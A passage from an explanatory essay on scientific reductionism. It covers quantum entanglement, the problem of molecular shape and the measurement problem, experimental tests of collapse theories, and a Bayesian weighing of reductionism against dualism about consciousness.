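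The pairs nevertheless differ. Horizontal spin states are combinations of vertical ones, with ↑ = (→ + ←)/√2 and ↓ = (→ − ←)/√2. Substituting these gives

singlet: (←→ − →←)/√2

triplet: (→→ − ←←)/√2

If physicists measure both horizontal spins, the results are always opposite for the singlet and always the same for the triplet. The difference matters in chemistry too, because two hydrogen atoms bond only if their electrons are in the singlet state.

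The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics* describes a system as nonseparable when the states of its parts do not constitute the state of the whole. This never happens in classical physics. A philosopher on AskPhilosophers called the exception in quantum physics the only clear case of holism that came to mind.

The parts would still determine the whole if each electron carried hidden instructions that fixed its measurement results in advance. In 1964 Bell showed how to test this. A certain combination of correlations can be at most 2 if the instructions are local, but quantum mechanics allows up to about 2.83. In 2015 Bas Hensen and colleagues measured 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20, for electrons 1.3 kilometres apart. Bohm's theory is consistent with such results because its particles influence one another at a distance.

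Two entangled pairs of particles can match in the properties of each particle and still differ as pairs, so reductionists have to give up the claim that the properties of the smallest parts, taken one at a time, determine everything else. David Lewis's picture made of dots is a bad model of nature in this respect, because the dots determine the whole picture. But the joint state of two electrons is still a physical state. It evolves according to the forces on the electrons and between them, and the same rule for combining systems applies to every pair, so no pair needs a special law of the kind Broad proposed. Reductionists can therefore include joint states among the lower-level facts, and those facts then determine everything about chemistry and biology.

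In 2010 the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued that the universe is probably one entangled system and is therefore more basic than its parts. Someone who accepts this can be a physicalist and can still explain headaches in terms of neurons, but cannot hold that explanation always ends with the smallest things. A reductionist who wants to allow for Schaffer's view has to redefine the lowest level as the most detailed physical description, whether or not that description divides the world into parts.

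### Where do molecules get their shapes?

Chemists explain much of how substances behave by the shapes of their molecules. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and dimethyl ether, a gas, both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but the atoms are joined in different ways. The full Schrödinger equation for the nuclei and electrons, however, is the same for both. Its lowest-energy solution has no particular shape and looks the same from every direction.

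In 1927, Friedrich Hund noticed a sharper version of the problem in molecules that come in left- and right-handed forms. As with Anderson's ammonia, the lowest-energy state is an equal superposition of the two forms, L and R, written (L + R)/√2. Yet chemists find molecules that are one or the other. They usually start their calculations with the nuclei in chosen positions (the *Born-Oppenheimer approximation*), and they often base those positions on what they already know about the molecule's structure.

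In *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, Hendry argues that molecular structure may be strongly emergent. On his view, molecules obey the laws of physics, but those laws leave open which structure a molecule has, and the structure itself supplies what the laws do not. He claims only that the scientific evidence for strong emergence in chemistry is at least as good as the evidence for reduction.

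Part of Hendry's case rests on confusing an equation with a state. Newton's law of gravity is the same in every direction, yet each planet moves in one particular plane because of how the solar system formed. Ethanol and dimethyl ether likewise obey the same equation but start from different arrangements of nuclei. Ethanol does not turn into dimethyl ether under ordinary conditions because strong bonds would have to break first. Reductionists can appeal to those starting arrangements, but this assumes that some earlier arrangement was definite. Hendry can still ask how a superposition of arrangements ever became one of them.

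Franklin and Seifert, in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, answer that this is the same question as why a pointer shows one reading. A molecule in the state (L + R)/√2 is in the same position as the pointer, and each theory of measurement deals with it in the same way:

- In the many-worlds theory, an isolated molecule usually has no definite shape. Its surroundings cause decoherence, typically within femtoseconds, and it then has a definite shape in each world.
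- In Bohm's theory, the nuclei always have positions, but before decoherence they can move in ways that do not match the structures chemists draw.
- In collapse theories, the superposition lasts until the molecule becomes entangled with something large enough to collapse.

In all three cases the shape comes from the lower level, and strong emergence adds nothing to the explanation. Franklin and Seifert also point out that some asymmetries have an ordinary cause. Sugar from living things, for example, all has the same handedness, presumably because the processes that make it are asymmetrical.

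Fortin and Lombardi (2021), in *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, call this answer too optimistic. They argue that solving the measurement problem would be relevant but not enough to account for structure as chemists understand it. Esser, in *Relational Quantum Mechanics, Causal Composition, and Molecular Structure*, adds that nobody has detailed models of how interactions shape most molecules. Both objections are fair, since choosing between the Bohm and Everett interpretations does not give the angle of a bond. Franklin and Seifert themselves leave aside how chemists justify treating the nuclei as fixed.

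Recent calculations fill part of this gap. Lang, Cezar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Definition of Molecular Structure*, studied D₃⁺, which consists of three nuclei of heavy hydrogen and two electrons, without fixing the nuclei in place at any stage. They drew three million random arrangements of the particles, using the probabilities given by the full quantum state, and rotated 30,000 of them to line up. The typical arrangement was an almost perfect equilateral triangle with sides of 0.89 ångströms, compared with 0.87 when chemists fix the nuclei. The quantum state looks round only because it includes the triangle at every angle. So the lower-level description already contained the shape, as a correlation between the nuclei. Lang and colleagues say it is still an open problem why handed molecules occur in one form or the other. Explaining that requires a theory of measurement.

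Peverati (2026), in *Where does a molecule begin?*, calculated how a molecule takes form as its nuclei get heavier, using a system of one electron and two identical positive particles. If the positive particles are protons, each 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, the system is the simplest molecule, a hydrogen molecule missing one electron. The system can rotate without falling apart once the positive particles are 4.208 times as heavy as the electron, and can vibrate once they are 9.526 times as heavy. The Born-Oppenheimer approximation puts these thresholds at 5.54 and 11.08. The approximation changes where molecular behaviour begins in this system, but the behaviour also appears without it. This is evidence against the view that chemists can get structure only by assuming it.

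### What experimenters have tested

Most theories of measurement make the same predictions, but collapse theories do not. Each collapse should jolt particles slightly, and charged particles emit radiation when jolted. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for the resulting X-rays in several tonnes of liquid xenon under a mountain in Italy. They tested a later, smoother form of the 1986 theory, in which the amount of radiation depends on the collapse rate divided by the square of the collapse width. The 1986 values give 10⁻¹⁶/(10⁻⁷)² = 0.01 in standard units. The team found no excess X-rays and set an upper limit of 0.003, which ruled out the original values for the first time.

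Supporters can lower the rate only so far, because they usually require a superposition of a barely visible speck to collapse within about a hundredth of a second, before anyone could see it. They can also change the kind of jolt. The X-ray limits assume "white" noise, which shakes particles at every frequency. Noise without high frequencies would produce far fewer X-rays. In a related theory that links collapse to gravity, such a change lowers the smallest length the theory allows for blurring a particle's mass from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres to about 10⁻¹⁴, according to *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026).

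Other physicists look for the point at which superpositions stop. Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, sent clumps of more than 7,000 sodium atoms through three gratings made of ultraviolet light. Each clump was about 8 nanometres wide and had a mass of about 170,000 daltons, more than many proteins. Its position was spread over more than ten times its width, and the clumps produced interference fringes. Particles on classical paths can also produce fringes in this apparatus, so the team varied the power of the middle grating. The strength of the fringes changed as quantum mechanics predicts, not as classical physics predicts.

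No boundary between quantum and classical objects has appeared so far, which counts against any version of textbook collapse that puts one below this size. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the 1986 collapse rate. In the smoother form of the theory, the rate for a small clump grows with the square of the number of protons and neutrons. For 170,000 of them, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per second. The clumps spent only about a hundredth of a second between the gratings, so fewer than one in ten million should have collapsed. The team saw even stronger fringes with clumps of up to a million daltons, but at that mass the quantum and classical predictions were too close to distinguish. To tell them apart, the team would have to slow the clumps from 160 metres a second to about 25. *Reflections on future problems in cluster science* (2026) describes interference at around a million daltons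 as a current aim.

Physicists remain divided. More than 1,100 researchers answered a survey by the journal *Nature* in 2025, and Scientific American reports that 36 per cent favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the name for the views of Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. Another 17 per cent chose views that treat quantum theory as concerning only knowledge or information, 15 per cent many worlds, 7 per cent Bohm's theory, 4 per cent spontaneous collapse and 4 per cent the relational view. Only 24 per cent thought their favourite was correct, rather than merely adequate or useful. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks down the results by career stage and shows that all generations disagree among themselves.

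About a quarter of those physicists therefore favour one of the three theories that explain measurement from below. The rest need not oppose reductionism. Among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, 63 per cent regarded the quantum state as information about the probabilities of results, while 29 per cent thought it represents something real. Those who regard it as information don't need a law by which large devices change the state of an electron. Such a law would make measurement a case of strong emergence, but disagreement among physicists does not.

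## How should a Bayesian revise confidence in reductionism?

The calculated energy of the hydrogen molecule supports reductionism and the unexplained feel of a headache counts against it, but neither settles the matter. To weigh such evidence, Bayesians give each hypothesis a *prior*, its probability before they consider the evidence, and multiply it by a *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. They then rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives each hypothesis's new probability, its *posterior*. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses cannot change the odds between them.

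### Starting from one third each

Consider three hypotheses:

- R: everything reduces, including conscious experience.
- L: everything reduces except conscious experience.
- S: many levels are irreducible, in chemistry and biology as well as psychology.

"Reduces" here covers both the ontological and the explanatory claims. L is close to what Melnyk calls near-physicalism, and S is close to what he calls emergentism.

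Suppose someone gives each hypothesis a prior of one third. The likelihoods below are illustrative rather than measured, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the calculation.

| Evidence | Likelihoods (R, L, S) | R | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Past successes of reduction | 0.5, 0.5, 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| No accepted theory of consciousness so far | 0.7, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
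| Close dependence of experience on the brain | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

In the first step, multiplying one third by each likelihood gives 0.167, 0.167 and 0.007. Dividing each by their sum, 0.34, gives 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. S falls because physicists and biologists should have found an irreducible level by now if nature were full of them. R and L stay equal because both imply that reduction works everywhere outside consciousness.

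The second step favours L. If experience doesn't reduce, there is no correct reductive theory of it to find, so L and S get a likelihood of 1. If R is true, there is such a theory, but the brain is so complicated that scientists could easily have missed it so far.

The third step favours R. A small brain injury can remove a person's experience of colour. We would expect this if experiences are brain processes, but not if they belong to a soul that can function without the brain.

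But property dualists such as those Gertler describes expect the same dependence, because they think laws of nature link experience to the brain. If L includes such laws, the dependence is as probable under L as under R. Raising L's likelihood from 0.3 to 0.9 leaves R at 0.41 and L at 0.59. If half of L's prior belongs to the version with laws and half to the version with souls, L's likelihood averages 0.6 and R ends at 0.51.

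*Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (Mørch 2023) reports physicalists' reply that their explanation is simpler because it needs no extra laws. For a Bayesian, simplicity is a reason to give a hypothesis a higher prior. With priors of ½ for R and ¼ each for L and S, R has a posterior of 0.58 even if L includes the laws. S does badly on all of these assumptions, but whether R or L ends up more probable depends on how much weight one gives to simplicity.

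### What the measurement problem is worth

Physicists' disagreement about quantum measurement is further evidence, but it barely distinguishes between the hypotheses. Most of the rival theories make the same predictions, so physicists would probably still disagree even if one that explains measurement in terms of the behavior of smaller parts were true. A likelihood of 0.8 for both R and L seems reasonable. The likelihood for S might be slightly higher, since a basic law about measuring devices would be an irreducible law about large objects. Even if it were 1, the final figures in the table would stay at 0.67, 0.32 and 0.01.

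Someone who suspects that consciousness causes collapse might also give L a likelihood of 1, which would lower R to 0.62. That likelihood is generous, because most dualists don't hold this view and the disagreement isn't evidence for it.

The lack of a theory of consciousness is stronger evidence, because nobody has even a candidate mechanism. Melnyk adds that physicalism can be true only if quantum mechanics has a realist interpretation, one on which it describes what exists, and physicists resolve its conflict with general relativity. L also requires physics to describe what everything except experience is made of, so both R and L would become less probable if physicists failed to find such an interpretation or resolve the conflict.

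### Ten successes out of ten

The 0.02 for S rests on a judgement about science's record. It would be more objective to count successes and calculate what they imply. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for doing this. Suppose reductions succeed in some unknown proportion of cases, and every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. The probability of n successes in a row is then 1/(n + 1). After n successes, the probability that the next z cases will all succeed is therefore

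(n + 1)/(n + z + 1)

After ten successes in ten attempts, the rule gives a probability of 11/12, or 0.92, that the next case will succeed and 11/16, or 0.69, that the next five all will. As the number of future cases, z, grows without limit, this probability falls to zero, so the rule gives zero probability to the claim that everything reduces, however many successes scientists have had.

The problem also arises in finite populations. In 1918, before his work on emergence, C. D. Broad showed that if the first m balls drawn from an urn of n balls are black, the probability that all n are black is (m + 1)/(n + 1) (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). After ten black balls from an urn of a thousand, that probability is about 0.01.

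The zero comes from assuming that every proportion is equally probable, which gives any single proportion, including exactly 1, a probability of zero. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, trace the first specific remedy to the biologist Haldane, who in 1932 gave the universal law a separate prior probability. Suppose that prior is ½. Ten successes in ten attempts are certain if the law is true, and have a probability of 1/11 if it is false and every proportion is equally probable. The *likelihood ratio*, the first probability divided by the second, is 11, so the ten successes raise the law's probability from ½ to 11/12. The probability that the next five cases all succeed is then 0.97, compared with 0.69 without the separate prior.

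This 11/12 equals Laplace's figure for the next case, but it is the probability that every case will succeed. This probability depends heavily on the prior. Ten successes raise it to 0.55 from a prior of 0.1, but only to 0.10 from a prior of 0.01. So a reductionist can't get a high probability for a universal claim from a count of successes alone. She also needs some reason to take the claim seriously beforehand, such as the fact that the same particles and forces turn up everywhere.

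How much successes support a law also depends on the rival it is compared with. Haldane's calculation uses a rival on which every rate of failure is equally probable. If the rival instead implies that about ten cases in eleven succeed on average, a formula in Wagenmakers and colleagues gives a likelihood ratio of only 2, and the law's probability rises from ½ to ⅔. L is a more extreme rival of this kind. It allows no failures outside consciousness, so no number of successes there can favour R over L.

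It is also unclear what counts as one success. Laplace's rule gives a probability of ⅔ that the next case will succeed if all of chemistry is a single case, but 0.999999 if each of a million molecules is a case. Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. By the same rule, the chance that it would rise every day for another 5,000 years was only about one half. Norton uses the sunrise to illustrate the "spurious precision" he finds in much Bayesian analysis, and the same criticism applies to the table above.

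The mathematician Augustus De Morgan gave a good answer in 1847, which Wagenmakers and colleagues quote. He regarded figures like Laplace's as minimums for someone who knows only the run of successes. A person with good reason to expect uniform laws can learn as much from one case as someone else would from many. Chemists, for instance, treat the hydrogen molecule as stronger evidence than one ball drawn from an urn, because the equation that explains its bond also applies to the electrons and nuclei in every other molecule.

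### Which successes should count?

Scientists don't choose their problems at random, and they seldom publish failed attempts at reduction. Suppose S is true and half of all systems are irreducible. If researchers chose ten systems at random, the chance that all ten would reduce is about one in a thousand. But if they work only on systems that look manageable, and 95 per cent of those reduce even if S is true, that chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If R makes ten successes certain in either case, the likelihood ratio in its favour falls from about 1,000 to less than 2. According to Zabell, Broad recognised a similar problem with counting black ravens, because the observer sees only those in her own neighbourhood.

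Selection weakens the case against S less than this example suggests, because reductionists did not choose all the test cases. Broad chose chemical bonding, and vitalists chose fermentation and the development of embryos. A success where opponents predicted failure is stronger evidence than one in a case reductionists chose because it looked easy. A success is also stronger evidence if the study could have revealed a failure. The calculations for the hydrogen molecule could have done so, but the simulation of a whole cell would probably have missed a small extra force.

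The successes are not independent either. Biochemists rely on the chemical bonds that quantum theory explains, and cell biologists rely on biochemistry. Suppose each of ten successes is 72.5 per cent as probable under S as under R. If the ten are independent, all ten together are 0.725¹⁰ = 0.04 times as probable under S, which is the ratio in the table. If they amount to only three independent successes, the ratio is 0.38. S then ends with a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.01, and R with 0.63. Most of the evidence against S therefore comes from treating physics, chemistry and biology as many separate tests.

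In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a problem about old evidence. If a person is already certain of a fact, learning it again can't change her probabilities. Everyone in this debate already knows that chemistry has succeeded, so old successes like this seem unable to support anything. The usual answer is to ask what someone who did not know the fact should have thought. Here, that could be a philosopher in 1900 who has heard of R, L and S but not of quantum mechanics or DNA. The priors in the table have to be hers. Someone who believes in R today because of past successes, and uses that belief as a prior, would count those successes twice, which would lower the probability of S in the table from 0.02 to 0.0008.

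Hindsight can distort the hypotheses as well as the priors. L's one exception is the thing nobody has reduced. If someone had invented L after seeing where reduction succeeded, it would deserve a low prior, since someone in 1900 might just as well have made the exception for life. But the idea is older than those successes. Mørch traces it to Leibniz, who in 1714 imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill and argued that a visitor inside would never find anything to explain a perception. That was more than two centuries before anyone derived a chemical bond.

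### The optimistic induction

Many physicalists think past successes do favour R over L. Mørch attributes the argument to Smart and Melnyk, among others. Before the scientific revolution, people thought the stars and planets were made of a special kind of matter, because they moved in circles while things on Earth fell in straight lines. They explained diseases by evil spirits, and later generations explained life by vital forces. Scientists found physical explanations for all of these, so these physicalists infer that they will probably find one for consciousness too. Philosophers call this the *optimistic induction*. It goes further than the argument for causal closure, because its conclusion covers experience itself as well as bodily movement.

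Motsinger (2012), in *Physicalism and Evidence*, finds two inductions in a related argument by Papineau. The first is that physicists have never included minds among their basic ingredients, so they never will. The second is that physicists have explained more and more, so they will eventually explain what psychologists now explain by referring to minds. Physicalists need both, because physics could avoid minds forever and still leave experience unexplained. Motsinger concludes that the inductions justify physicalism only for someone with unusual standards of evidence. The second induction is weaker, because the share of things that physics explains could grow every year without ever reaching 100 per cent.

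The standard objection to the optimistic induction is that it begs the question. Physicalists assume that consciousness resembles the rest of nature in the relevant way. Dualists deny this because they think an explanation of everything the brain does would still leave out how a headache feels.

Zanotti (2022), in *Consciousness, Neuroscience, and Physicalism*, grants that physicalists can avoid this charge but argues that the induction still fails because its justification does not carry over to its conclusion. An example from the philosopher Fred Dretske shows how this can happen. A zoo visitor sees a striped, horse-like animal and concludes that it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule painted to look like one. But a painted mule would look the same, so she needs some reason besides the animal's appearance to rule that out. Similarly, past successes may justify expecting a physical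 theory of consciousness only for someone who already has reason to think that consciousness is physical.

The table supports much of this objection. The stripes rule out a lion, which makes both "zebra" and "painted mule" more probable. Similarly, past successes nearly rule out S and raise both R and L from 0.33 to 0.49. So they support physicalism in the sense of making it more probable, but not against the rival that most of its critics hold.

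Physicalists have two better replies. The first is that the history of science is also evidence about how well people recognise exceptions. Some astronomers, chemists and biologists were sure that their subject was beyond physical explanation, and they were wrong. If L's prior rests on a similar feeling about consciousness, it should be lower. This reply has some force, but it rests on only three or four cases, and the vitalists' doubts differed in kind from the dualist's.

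The second reply is that scientists have already explained a good deal about the rest of the mind, such as how brains process information and produce behaviour. This is evidence against a broad version of L, on which thinking and deciding are also non-physical, but not against the version most dualists hold today, which is limited to felt experience.

### Why a missing explanation counts

If a successful theory of consciousness would be evidence for reductionism, the lack of one must be evidence against it. A person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might have after looking, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, so if one result would raise it, the other must lower it. This holds even though science is unfinished, which reductionists sometimes give as a reason for not counting the lack of a theory against them.

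In the table, for example, the probability of R is 0.49 after the first step. The chance that scientists would have an accepted theory of consciousness by now is 0.3 if R is true and zero if L or S is true, so the overall chance was 0.49 × 0.3, or about 0.15. Had a theory appeared, the probability of R would have risen to 1. If none appears, it must fall to 0.40 for the average to remain 0.49, because 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.49.

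How far confidence in reductionism should fall after a failed search depends on how hard people have looked and how difficult the problem is. Seeing no car in a dark garage is weak evidence that there isn't one until you turn on the light. Neuroscientists have had good tools for only a few decades and have never recorded every neuron in a human brain, so the fall should be modest for now. If failure so far had been 95 per cent probable given R, the probability of R would have dropped only to 0.48.

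Physicalists who attribute the explanatory gap to people's concepts of experience expect it to last forever, so the lack of a theory is not evidence against their view. They would have to lower their confidence if somebody closed the gap. However, their view is not R as defined here, because it gives up the explanatory claim for consciousness.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

The table's probabilities add up to 1 only because it leaves out every other possibility, such as idealism, the view that the physical world itself depends on minds. Most forms of panpsychism belong under L, since they treat experience as basic, though they need no separate laws connecting it to the brain. *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness* acknowledges a similar simplification. It argues for God's existence by comparing theism with naturalism as if there were no other options, and calls this assumption a "useful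 falsehood", a borrowed phrase.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes a more careful method, which reserves some probability for a *catch-all* hypothesis that every available theory is false. If the catch-all ends with a probability of 0.2, R falls from 0.67 to 0.54 and L from 0.32 to 0.26. Nobody can calculate the catch-all's likelihoods, because nobody knows what the missing theories would imply about the evidence. The ratio of R to L stays the same, so a Bayesian can still say which is more probable. But she can't infer that R is probably true merely because it beats the listed alternatives. The list may omit the true theory, as a 1900 list of explanations for the chemical bond would have omitted quantum mechanics.

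### What would change the numbers most

Some possible findings would have much larger effects than another routine success in chemistry.

- **A molecule that departs from quantum theory.** Suppose neither errors nor an unknown particle or force could explain the departure. If S gave this a probability of 0.1 and R and L each gave it 0.001, S would rise from 0.01 to 0.46.
- **A mature neuroscience with no theory of experience.** Suppose researchers could record and simulate a whole human brain and had still made no progress on the gap after a century. If R's likelihood for the missing theory fell from 0.7 to 0.2, R would end at 0.37 instead of 0.67. If L includes laws linking brain and experience, R would end at 0.17 instead of 0.41.
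- **A derivation of what an experience is like.** This would take R close to 1. It would not be enough to predict from someone's neurons which colours she finds similar, because dualists expect such predictions to succeed too.
- **Neurons that break the known laws only in conscious brains.** If physiologists found ion channels opening without a physical cause in people who were awake, and never in people under anaesthetic, causal closure would fail. A version of L in which the mind acts on the brain would then overtake R.
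- **Experience without brain activity.** Suppose patients could reliably describe hidden pictures that they had been shown only while their brains were inactive. This would count heavily against R and against laws that tie each experience to a brain state, and it would revive the belief in a soul that can perceive by itself.
- **A cause of quantum collapse.** If superpositions ended only when a conscious being looked, L would gain a great deal. If they ended at a rate that depended only on the number of particles, the measurement problem would no longer give S any advantage, but R and L would stay level.
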